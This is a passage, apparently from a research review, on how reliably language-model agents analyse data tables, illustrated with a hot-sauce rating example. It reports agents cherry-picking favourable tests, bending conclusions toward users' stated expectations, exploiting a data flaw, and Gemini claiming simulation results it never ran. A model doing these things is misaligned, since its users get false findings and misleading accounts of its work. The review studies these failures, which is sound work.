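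Shuffling instead tests whether the model finds a relationship after someone has removed it from the data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), using 11 published datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, it did 100 runs on the real data and 100 on data with every column shuffled separately. Both sets of runs included distractions such as anonymous column names or a user who expected a particular answer.

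Answers on whether teachers' looks affect their ratings averaged 70 on the real data and 7 on the shuffled data, with practically no overlap. Answers on whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results averaged 56 and 17, but those on the real data varied so much that the two sets overlapped by 28%. This was above the researchers' limit of 20%, so they did not consider the "yes" well grounded.

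Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one check. In five of these, the agent's average answer was still "no", so the failures do not show that it usually invented a relationship. But Rewolinski and colleagues found that a single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11. Most verdicts stabilized within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more.

When a table has very few rows, shuffling can produce a gap between groups by chance. As calculated earlier, about 7% of the ways to assign the sauce ratings produce a gap of at least 0.6 between fruit and tomato. A model that reports such a gap in a shuffled table may be reading it correctly, so the tester has to recalculate the averages after every shuffle. Shuffling also leaves each column's average and range unchanged, so claims about those should not change.

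Replacing the names with codes can make the analysis worse, because background knowledge sometimes helps when data are scarce, as a later section explains. The coded table is more useful for comparison with the named one than as a permanent replacement for it.

Even a claim that passes the swap test may be unsupported. Suppose a model writes that fruit sauces are "gaining popularity", and after the swap it writes this about tomato sauces. The claim responds to the ratings, but neither version of the table can support it, because each shows ratings from only one point in time.

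## Simulations with known answers and repeated runs

Claims about real consumers are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what consumers want. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the numbers, so the researcher knows the answer. Null data come from a rule that leaves out a given pattern. Any report of that pattern is then a false positive, however sensible the reasoning. The false-positive rate is the share of null datasets in which an analyst reports the pattern.

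The ideal false-positive rate is low but not zero. Chance alone can produce a convincing pattern, and a statistical test at the usual 5% level is designed to produce a false positive in about 5% of null datasets. One wrong answer therefore proves little, and researchers need many datasets to estimate the rate. They also need datasets with a real pattern, because an analyst who always answers "no trend" makes no false positives but misses every real trend.

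Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled the columns of published datasets, and their coding agent still sometimes answered with a strong "yes". They report that in these cases the agent either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking for a confidence estimate did not help much. A second agent estimated how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer, but on the shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the repeats' results.

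### Forecasting returns with and without a signal

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured false positives and missed signals on the same task. Each dataset held 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight other series that might help to predict them. Liu generated the returns with a simple rule:

next month's return = constant + β × this month's predictor + random noise

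In the datasets where β was zero, the predictor explained none of the variation in returns. In the rest, one of the eight series explained 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of it, and the other seven were irrelevant. None of the series had a meaningful name.

Four agents analysed the data by writing and running Python code: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Each could build a forecasting model and then had to judge whether the model would beat a benchmark, the average of all past returns, over the next 360 months. The instructions allowed the agents to conclude that no model would.

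For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on the eight series and on the average return of the past year. Liu corrected for the nine tests with Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than dividing the 0.05 threshold by nine.

| Analyst | Reported a gain, no signal (%) | Reported a gain, 1% signal (%) | Success after reporting a gain (%) | Average stated chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
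| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | 74 | 41 | 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44 | 84 | 35 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 44 | 8 | 54 |
| Regression test | 8 | 56 | – | – |

The first column covers 110 null datasets. The regression test gave false positives on about nine of them (8%), whereas an exact 5% test would average five or six. Part of the excess arose by chance, because these datasets contained unusually many irrelevant series that happened to look useful. All four agents did significantly worse than the test on the same data.

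Terra found the weak signal 84% of the time, against 56% for the regression test, but it also reported gains far more often when there was no signal. To account for this, Liu loosened the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. None of the three commercial agents then had a clear advantage over the test, and Qwen3-32B was 26 to 42 points worse, depending on the matching method. The comparison somewhat favours the test, because the only real signals were of the simple kind that it is meant to detect.

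The last two columns cover all signal strengths. All four agents were overconfident, and their stated probabilities predicted which models would succeed almost no better than their plain verdicts did.

### The effect of a 5% rule

Under the original instructions, each agent decided how much evidence was enough. In a second experiment, Liu added one sentence instructing the agent to report a gain only if it could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, accounting for every specification it had tried. The sentence did not specify which test to use.

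| Model | No signal, without rule (%) | No signal, with rule (%) | 1% signal, without rule (%) | 1% signal, with rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | 3 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 0 | 59 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 | 1 | 71 | 15 |

Liu ran Sol and Terra again without the rule for this comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those in the first table.

False positives nearly disappeared, but Sol and Terra also lost most of their correct detections. A regression test about as strict as Opus had become would detect the weak signal roughly 39% of the time, so Opus's 45% is reasonable. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect it about 25% of the time, well above Sol's 6% and Terra's 15%. Both seem to have become stricter than the rule required.

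Whether the rule is worth using depends on how common real signals are. If one dataset in ten contains the 1% signal and the rest contain none, the rule would raise the share of Opus's positive reports that are right from about one in five to more than three in five. However, Opus would then miss more than half of the real signals.

The beer festival study's instruction not to invent trends worked much less well. The models there were far smaller, but the wording may also matter. Liu's sentence gave the agents a criterion they could check by calculation, while "do not invent trends" does not define what counts as inventing one. Even so, Liu could not show that the rule keeps false positives to 5%, because the data are compatible with a true rate of up to 8% for Opus.

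Researchers can also use a fixed statistical test, instead of the agent's own judgment, to decide whether a dataset contains a signal. Liu applied such a test to the agents' forecasts for the 360 months they had not seen. False positives stayed at or below 5%, but the test detected the 1% signal in only 25% to 28% of the commercial agents' datasets.

### Asking for a finding

Liu's agents could answer that there was nothing to find, but a producer who asks "What are the trends?" does not explicitly offer that option. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested this kind of request by giving four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asking for "one compelling, defensible finding". Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

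Sol had been the most cautious of Liu's four agents, with false positives in 16% to 20% of null datasets. The two studies used different data and tasks, so the wording of the request cannot fully explain the jump to 88%. But a request for a compelling finding encourages a wide search, just as a request for trends does.

The agents often tried to correct for this multiple-comparisons problem, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that these corrections failed because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to count. They propose rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data to see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable. In one application, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. In another, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis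 every time. In simulations, correcting for the tendency to choose analyses with favourable results brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. A table of eight sauces, however, has too few rows to divide this way.

### Searching within a single question

A search can produce false positives even when the question is fixed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, showed this with simulated experiments built on real databases, including Amazon book reviews and the beer-rating site RateBeer. They randomly assigned customers, products or other units to treatment and control groups, but the treatment did nothing. They then asked the model whether the treatment had a significant effect, and told it that the product team believed the treatment worked.

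The model could choose only how to adjust for people's earlier activity. Some people rate far more beers than others, so this adjustment can make the estimate of an effect on the number of ratings more precise. An analyst can measure earlier activity in many ways, such as the number of ratings in the past 90 days or their trend over a year. Any of these measures is legitimate if the analyst chooses it before seeing the results.

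Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments and had ten rounds to try different adjustments. In one version, they saw the estimate and p-value for each adjustment on the complete data and then chose which to report. Between 9.6% and 12.5% of their results were false positives, depending on the model. In the other version, the data arrived in ten batches, and the models had to choose their analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results, so they could apply what they learned only to later batches. The false-positive rates fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

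He and colleagues say that searching on complete data doubles the false-positive rate from the expected 5%. In their experiments, however, the models' first analyses, which involved no search, had a rate of 7.5%. The pooled rate for searching on complete data was 11.1%, about one and a half times as high. With batches, the pooled rate was 6.8%, so settling on the analysis first removed the effect of the search.

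When He and colleagues applied the adjustments that the models had proposed in the batch version to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate returned to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The batch version's lower rate had therefore come from the order of events rather than from better adjustments. A sauce maker can use the same principle by choosing a comparison after one tasting and testing it only on the next.

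Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The rate here was much lower, probably because all ten analyses compared the same two groups on the same outcome and so gave similar results. An open request for findings lets a model switch to a different outcome or comparison, which creates many more opportunities for a false positive. This may explain much of the difference between the 11% here and the 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues found.

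### Many analysts and one dataset

With real data, the true answer is usually unknown, but repeating an analysis shows how much the answer depends on who does it. Human analysts disagree too. When 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence that they did and 9 did not.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American investment fund. They ran 100 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each whether six quantities had changed over time. One of the quantities was daily trading volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by nearly 5% a year.

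Both answers are correct, because the price of a share rose. Similarly, if a sauce maker sells 1,000 bottles at €5.00 one year and 950 at €5.60 the next, her sales rise by 6.4% in euros but fall by 5% in bottles. A model's report that says only that "sales are growing" is arithmetically correct, but it omits a choice that matters to her, which is whether to measure sales in euros or bottles.

Agents that chose the same measure of volume agreed closely. Agents also agreed when the question defined its terms. The prompt defined the bid-ask spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that the spread had narrowed, most by 6.2% to 6.7% a year.

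The method can differ systematically between models. Every Opus agent measured the market's efficiency with one standard statistic, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. Repeating a request with one model may therefore not reveal a method that a different model would use.

Agreement is also easy to produce artificially. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents five highly rated reports, which measured volume in different ways, 91% of the agents changed their measure. Most of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and vice versa. The agents seem to have copied an example without considering whether it suited the question.

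Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, used a more ordinary task, similar to combining a producer's yearly records. Six models had to write code that merged 12 annual files of government appointments, identified reappointments, calculated rates and fitted a line. They made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt and settings. Results differed between identical requests, even at the setting that makes a model's output least random. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to conclude there was one.

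The differences came mainly from how the models prepared the data. Some models left out files or misread years, while others differed in how they sorted records or treated missing names. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times and looking at the spread of results. The models in this test wrote their code in one attempt and could not inspect the output, so an agent that can check its own work might do better.

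### Legitimate differences and errors

A spread of answers is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what caused it. The disagreements in these studies fall into four groups.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Is it an error? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different quantity | Dollars or shares | No | Name the quantity in the request |
| A different method for the same quantity | A straight line or a constant percentage change | No, if both suit the data | Report both when the conclusion changes |
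| A mistake | Omitting one year's file | Yes | Count the files and rows |
| Choosing an analysis for its result | Reporting the most favourable of many | Yes, even if the analysis itself is sound | Choose before seeing the results |

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four models analysed three datasets, including the one on red cards, in 4,946 runs. Each run had to test a given hypothesis by estimating a quantity the researchers had specified. Another model then reviewed the full record of each run and rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or had other serious faults. It passed only 67% of the runs. With neutral instructions, the reviewer rejected 5% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 29% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by Qwen3 Coder 480B.

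The agents' estimates still differed after the faulty runs were removed. On a question about television news and political views, even the accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive. Although the quantity to estimate had been named, the results varied because the agents chose different control variables and ways of combining survey years.

The automatic review was also imperfect, because it did not consistently catch cases where the agent confused the direction of its result, for example by reporting support for a hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. These errors occurred in just under 1% of runs, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

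### How stated expectations move the answer

People who ask for an analysis often reveal what result they hope for. Liu used 160 simulated datasets, some with a signal and some without, to test the effect of one sentence about earlier research.

| Model | Told that a signal is very unlikely (%) | Told nothing (%) | Told that research indicates a real signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 46 | 61 |
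| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 38 | 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34 | 68 | 87 |

The figures show how often each agent reported a forecasting gain. Some influence from the optimistic sentence is reasonable, because an analyst should need less evidence for something that earlier research supports. But the sentence also increased false positives. A producer who writes "we know fruit is growing" before pasting in her table may be told that the data support her belief when they don't.

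Some sequences of returns in these datasets repeated, and a few models exploited this flaw to make forecasts. Terra did so most often with the optimistic or neutral prompt. When Liu counted those runs in the way least favourable to the result, Terra's gap between the optimistic and sceptical prompts was still 42 points, down from 53.

Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, while telling it to search for supporting evidence changed them much more. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that most strongly demanded support than with the most sceptical one. The reviewer rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was told to seek support, but this only partly closed the gap.

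A belief alone can influence an agent more when the agent has to search for longer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents opposing views on four research questions, such as whether coffee is good for health and whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They asked the agents for rigorous analysis and never for a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the hundred to report.

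In the first round, agents assigned opposing views had nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, two agents found similar negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration role took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration role suspected that differences between countries had distorted its estimate, so it adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable, but each agent chose the one that favoured its assigned view.

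Miao and colleagues also repeated the immigration analysis on null data, which they made by randomly separating the immigration figures from people's attitudes. The gap between the two groups of agents shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. The remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices, because the data could not have caused it.

Reading the finished reports would not have revealed this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The experts agreed with each other only weakly, so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis was sound. They also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis and none of the other 99 the agent had tried.

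Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to put a single result in context. They collect many analyses of the same data that pass review, take the share that are at least as extreme as the reported result in the same direction, and double it. For the immigration question, 71% of the 4,392 such analyses gave a negative estimate. One human team's strongly significant negative result had an m-value of 0.03, which means that only about 1.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative.

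Two conclusions can also look more opposed than they are. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in American survey data and another to find none. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported no evidence of a link, but its margin of error ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict it. Fa and Culjak recommend using agents to look for ways a claim could fail, which is a better use of a second run than asking for more support.

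### From 700 months to a few rows

None of these error rates applies directly to a small production table. Liu's agents had 700 observations, the experiments by He and colleagues had between 450 and 3,000 units, and Gao and Xiao's trading data had over seven billion rows. Agents or supporting software also did the calculations with code, while a chatbot may read the cells without running any.

A signal as weak as Liu's would be undetectable in a short series. The strength of evidence in a simple regression depends roughly on n × R²/(1 − R²), where n is the number of observations and R² is the share of variation the predictor explains. With 700 months and an R² of 1%, this is about 7. With ten yearly figures, a predictor would have to explain about 41% of the variation to reach the same value.

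With four years of data, a strict rule can also rule out every trend, because even an unbroken rise fails the Mann–Kendall test at the 5% level. Without a rule, the false-positive rate depends on what the model counts as a trend. If it compares only the first and last years, it will find a rise or fall in every series of random figures unless the two values are equal. If it requires an unbroken rise or fall, it will find one in about 8% of those series. The published studies do not show which standard a chatbot uses when someone pastes in a few rows.

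Liu also hid the names of the series, but a producer's table has product names, which a model may associate with familiar trends. To measure the effect of these names, a tester could make a hundred or more tables of the same size as the producer's, with the same product names but random figures, and count how often the model reports a trend.

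## When background knowledge improves a small-sample analysis

A table with few rows contains little information, so knowing how similar products usually do can make an estimate more accurate. The experiments described so far treat a model's prior knowledge as a source of error, which makes sense when the aim is to find out whether the model has read the table. Statisticians have long combined prior knowledge with data, using a method that shows how much each influences the estimate.

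### Weighing a prior against a few ratings

Suppose the hot sauce maker wants to know the average score that her customers would give a new plum sauce. What she expects before the tasting is called a prior. It consists of a best guess and a standard deviation, which expresses how far off the guess might be. Bayesian inference combines the prior with the data. If the uncertainty in both is bell-shaped, the result is a weighted average:

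estimate = (prior precision × prior guess + data precision × average rating) ÷ (prior precision + data precision)

Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, each taster adds a precision of 1. The maker expects a score of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, based on her earlier fruit sauces. This prior has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4, so it counts as much as four tasters' ratings.

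Four people now taste the plum sauce and give it an average of 3.9. The estimate is 3.7, halfway between that average and the prior of 3.5. If her customers would give it an average of 3.3, using the prior has reduced the error from 0.6 to 0.4.

Suppose she had instead asked a model trained on a lot of writing about the fashion for fruity sauces, and it had predicted 4.5, also give or take 0.5. The estimate would then be 4.2, with an error of 0.9, which is larger than if she had ignored the prior.

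Those results are from one tasting. The next table gives the typical error (the root mean square) over many such tastings when the true score is 3.3.

| Tasters | Weight of the prior | Ratings alone | With the prior of 3.5 | With the prior of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

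With four tasters, the sound prior nearly halves the error and the wrong one increases it by 30%. With a hundred tasters, neither prior matters much. *LLM-BI* (2025) shows the same effect in a regression with 100 data points, where handwritten and model-supplied priors gave nearly identical results.

A prior can help without being exactly right. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) shows that, in a simple case like this one, adding the prior improves on the data alone at any sample size if the squared error of the guess is at most twice the prior's variance. Here, that allows an error of up to 0.71 points. The guess of 4.5 is off by 1.2 points, so it would help only if there were a single taster.

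The stated uncertainty therefore matters as much as the guess, and models are bad at stating it. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve the results.

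If the errors are normally distributed, even 44% coverage means the standard deviation should have been about 3.4 times as large. A prior that seems as informative as four tasters would then deserve about a third of the weight of one taster. Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals statistically, but this required questions with known answers, which a producer rarely has.

### Regressions on 20 rows

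Early results with priors from language models were encouraging. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) used them to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. Confirming whether someone had an infection required a urine test, so labelled data came in slowly. With the language model's priors, predictions reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than with a neutral prior.

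Zou and Liu ran a stricter test using regression, which predicts an outcome such as a house price from several features at once. Each feature has a coefficient, which gives its effect when the other features stay the same. They gave a language model the names and descriptions of the features, but none of the data, and it produced an expected value and a standard deviation for each coefficient. They then used these estimates as priors, combined them with as few as 20 rows of data, and measured the prediction error on other rows.

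Several classical priors, which contain no knowledge of the subject, served as a comparison. They assume that every effect is probably close to zero, and in some of them the data determine how close.

| Data | Model supplying the prior | Error, best classical prior | Error, model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
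| California housing, partly simulated | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25.1% |

Zou and Liu count this as a clear benefit on one benchmark, a marginal benefit on two and harm on the fourth. The New York result is the most convincing because the sales took place after the model was trained, so the model could not have memorised them. It could still have learned that larger houses cost more, which is the kind of knowledge a prior should contain. The benefit shrank to 2.2% with 50 rows and disappeared with 100.

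The harm on the real California data came from a few extreme test rows. On test rows within the range of the 20 training rows, Claude's prior gave a lower error than any classical prior.

The researchers also tested 18 problems, selected by a fixed rule, using only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. Its priors helped on six problems (by 1.7% to 7.4%), made little difference on eight, and hurt on four (by 8.8% to 57%). On the median problem, the error was about 1% higher than with the best classical prior. Two of the four failures were on artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data was generated, which is less of a concern for real production records.

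This comparison somewhat disadvantages the model, because it uses whichever classical prior did best on each problem, which an analyst can't know in advance. The model's priors gave a lower error than one fixed neutral prior on 14 of the 18 problems. Capstick and colleagues used the same neutral prior, which may partly explain why their results look better.

An analyst can also limit the harm by using the data to set the width of the prior. If the model's guesses fit the data badly, the prior becomes wider and counts for less. On the worst of the 18 problems, this reduced the harm from 57% to 2%. It also reduced some of the benefits, in one case from 7.4% to 1.5%.

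A table with very few rows provides little data to check a prior against. Zou and Liu also tried mixing the model's prior with a neutral one, weighting each by how well it fitted the data. In a test where the true effects were random, the model's prior was wrong by design but still received about 54% of the weight.

### What the model learns from the names

Zou and Liu asked for each prior twice, once with the real feature names and once with labels such as "feature_1" and no useful description. Without the names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every effect an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 1, which is the neutral prior. The benefit therefore came from the names. Gemini also gave values at or near zero. When they told it not to, it got the direction of the effects right 52% of the time, which is about chance.

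Feature names also mattered more than their descriptions. Gemini's priors hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems when the researchers kept the names but shuffled the one-line descriptions.

This matters for trend claims because the models formed all these expectations without seeing any rows. In the sauce table, the word "Mango" alone could lead a model to claim that fruit sauces are popular, whatever the ratings. Replacing the names with codes, as in the tests of altered tables, prevents such claims but also removes knowledge that could have improved the estimate.

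The models' background knowledge seems more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size. Zou and Liu made three datasets from known formulas, including one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and described each setting to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave every irrelevant variable an effect of zero, but its estimates of size were inaccurate. Across the whole study, 98% of the models' expected effects were multiples of 0.05, which suggests that they were round textbook figures. A sauce maker might reasonably use a model's expectation that a higher price goes with better ratings, but should not rely on its estimate of how many points ratings rise with each extra euro.

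### Why asking again adds little

People often check a model's answer by asking again, rewording the question or trying a different model. This works if the errors are independent, because they then tend to cancel out. In Zou and Liu's study, the errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, companies and rewordings, where 1 would mean an identical pattern of errors.

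Averaging K answers whose errors have a correlation of ρ is roughly equivalent to averaging K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.95, twenty answers are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. In the study, the average of 20 answers from Gemini was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

Treating the answers as independent shrinks the stated uncertainty without making the estimate any more accurate. On the diabetes data, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true effects contained 76% of them with one answer and 10% with twenty.

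Much of the models' shared error came from their tendency to report each feature's effect on its own, although a coefficient should give the effect with the other features held fixed. In the sauce table, the fruit sauces are also the expensive ones, so a model might attribute half a point to fruit and another half point to a higher price, counting the same half point twice. Telling the models to hold the other features fixed and giving them the correlations between features did little to correct this.

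Zou and Liu tested only one frontier model, so they could not measure how strongly errors correlate across frontier models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. If three chatbots all give the answer that fruity sauces are growing in popularity, that answer may come from the same trade articles, so the producer should not count them as three independent sources.

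Repeating an analysis can still show how much the result depends on the choice of method, as the studies of agents' differing conclusions found. But it can't reveal a mistaken belief that every run shares.

### A sales drop during the Spring Festival

A model can also go wrong by using too little background knowledge. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, AgentPoirot, that analysed regional sales and found a sharp drop in northern China's sales in early February. Nothing in the data explained the drop, so the agent attributed it to random variance. The drop coincided with the Spring Festival, a national holiday that disrupts business every year. A producer who accepted the agent's explanation might fail to plan for the same drop the following year.

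The paper uses this example as an illustration and does not show the sales data, so a reader can't check how well the holiday explains the drop. It also reports a test on 100 business datasets, in which a GPT-4o agent could search the web for background as needed. With search, the agent's score for matching the reference findings rose from 0.332 to 0.353. Prompting the model to write down relevant background from its training raised the score only to 0.337. The score uses only the closest match to each reference finding, so it would not show whether the extra background also led to more unsupported claims.

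In DDR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended data analysis, researchers faulted a model for explaining a company's figures by an acquisition that was not in the data. Here, the fault was leaving out a holiday that was also not in the data. Both judgements are reasonable, because the producer needs to hear about the holiday and to know that the explanation comes from outside the table. A better answer would be: "Sales fell sharply in early February. This coincides with the Spring Festival, which usually disrupts trade, but the table has no holiday column. Comparing the festival weeks of earlier years would show whether sales fall every year."

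### Stating the prior

Background knowledge becomes a problem when a model presents it as something it found in the table, as models often do. With numbers too, a model can avoid this by stating its prior separately from the data: "Your earlier fruit sauces suggest a score of about 3.5, give or take 0.5. Four tasters gave the plum sauce an average of 3.9. Together, these give an estimate of 3.7."

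A reader who distrusts the prior can ignore it and use the 3.9, or replace it with another. If the maker plans to launch any sauce that scores above 4, she would launch this one under the prior of 4.5 but not under the prior of 3.5. Her decision depends on which prior she believes, so she needs more tasters.

When a model reads a pasted table and writes a summary, nobody can see how much weight it gave to its own knowledge. Capstick and colleagues tried to infer this for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, by studying the predictions it made from rows in the prompt. They could confirm on only one of five datasets that it combined its knowledge with the data correctly.

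Newer models can do the calculation if the prompt states the prior and how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. For a single sauce, it can be done on a pocket calculator. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models were far off when they answered immediately, but nearly exact on simple problems when they could reason first. On harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it had a tool for running code, it ran the simulations and came close to the correct answer.

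If the prior comes from a model, the maker should ask for it before showing the model the ratings, because otherwise the same ratings could count twice. She should also ask in a separate conversation, since models follow supplied text less closely once they have given their own answer.

Research on consumer preferences also favours combining the two sources. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) combined a model's simulated answers with real survey responses about COVID-19 vaccine preferences, using a method that corrects for the model's biases. This reduced the data needed by 24.9% to 79.8%. Substituting the model's answers for human ones did not reduce the amount needed. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) used a model to supplement scarce human responses even though it predicted only 54% of vaccine choices correctly.

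No prior can turn a snapshot table into evidence of a trend. The eight-row sauce table contains no information about change over time, so its precision on that question is zero and the weighted average equals the prior. If a model reads the table and concludes that demand for fruit sauces is growing, that conclusion comes entirely from its prior. The model can still offer it as an expectation, preferably with a source, but not as a finding from the table.

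## Failures to follow the requested format

A model's answer can be correct but useless if it isn't in the format the user asked for. A sauce maker who requests five findings, each with its figures, may get four, or a page of general remarks. *Format compliance* means having the requested structure, fields, length and number of items, whether or not the content is correct. It matters most when a program has to read the answer, for example to fill a spreadsheet. Developers then usually ask for JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and lists, and supply a schema that lists the required fields and what each may contain.

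| Failure | Example from the sauce table | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable syntax | A missing bracket | A program |
| Text around the answer | "Here is your analysis:" before the data | A program, which can often remove it |
| Wrong or missing fields | "score" where the schema has "rating" | A program |
| Wrong number of items | Four findings instead of five | A program |
| Duplicated items | Mango listed twice | A program for exact copies, a reader for reworded ones |
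| A different task | Remarks about the tasters, not the sauces | Usually a reader |

A program can miss the last failure. In the beer festival test, Qwen3 commented on the judges instead of summarizing the trend, and its comments would have passed a format check if they had been in a field named "summary".

### How often models fail

Most recent models produce valid JSON nearly every time when the task is simple. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 5,000 questions about short texts, each with a schema for the answer. The median model met the schema 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 met it 99.97% of the time. Ministral-3 14B, a larger version of the beer test's Ministral, met it 90.9% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B 85.8%.

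Other tasks produced far more failures. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026), five models had to extract details such as sample sizes from 52 scientific articles. When the models handled one article at a time, 65.4% of the outputs from Qwen3.5 9B were broken, as were 41.5% of those from the 122B version. Gemma 4 31B had no broken outputs, although it is a quarter the size of the larger Qwen model. When all the articles on a subject were in one prompt, the Qwen rates fell to 16.9% and 10.3%.

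These failures were less serious than the rates suggest. When Qwen received one article at a time, most of its broken outputs were readable JSON that used the wrong name for the main list, such as "result" instead of "answers". A program can fix this by renaming the field, and Tan and colleagues repaired such outputs before calculating their main scores.

When all the articles were in one prompt, nearly all the broken Qwen outputs contained an empty list. An empty list was a failure in that task, but it is the correct answer when a model is asked for trends in a snapshot table, and a schema that requires at least one trend would reject it.

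Verma (2026) examined failures in 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* The prompt stated the schema, and a program checked each answer afterwards. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Cause | Share of 1,126 failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer wrapped in a code fence | 60.5 |
| Text or list outside the length limits | 23.4 |
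| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 11.2 |
| The schema itself returned instead of an answer | 3.4 |
| Other | 1.6 |

A code fence is a pair of marker lines that chat programs use to display a block of code. Haiku accounted for 878 of the failures, so the shares mostly reflect that model's failures. GPT-4o's most common failure was returning the schema, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was exceeding a length limit.

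Removing the code fence made only 48.0% of the fenced answers valid. Most of the others also had a field that was too long, but the error message sent back to the model listed only the unreadable JSON. Retrying still usually worked. Haiku failed its first attempt at all 475 steps, but succeeded within three retries on 451 of them.

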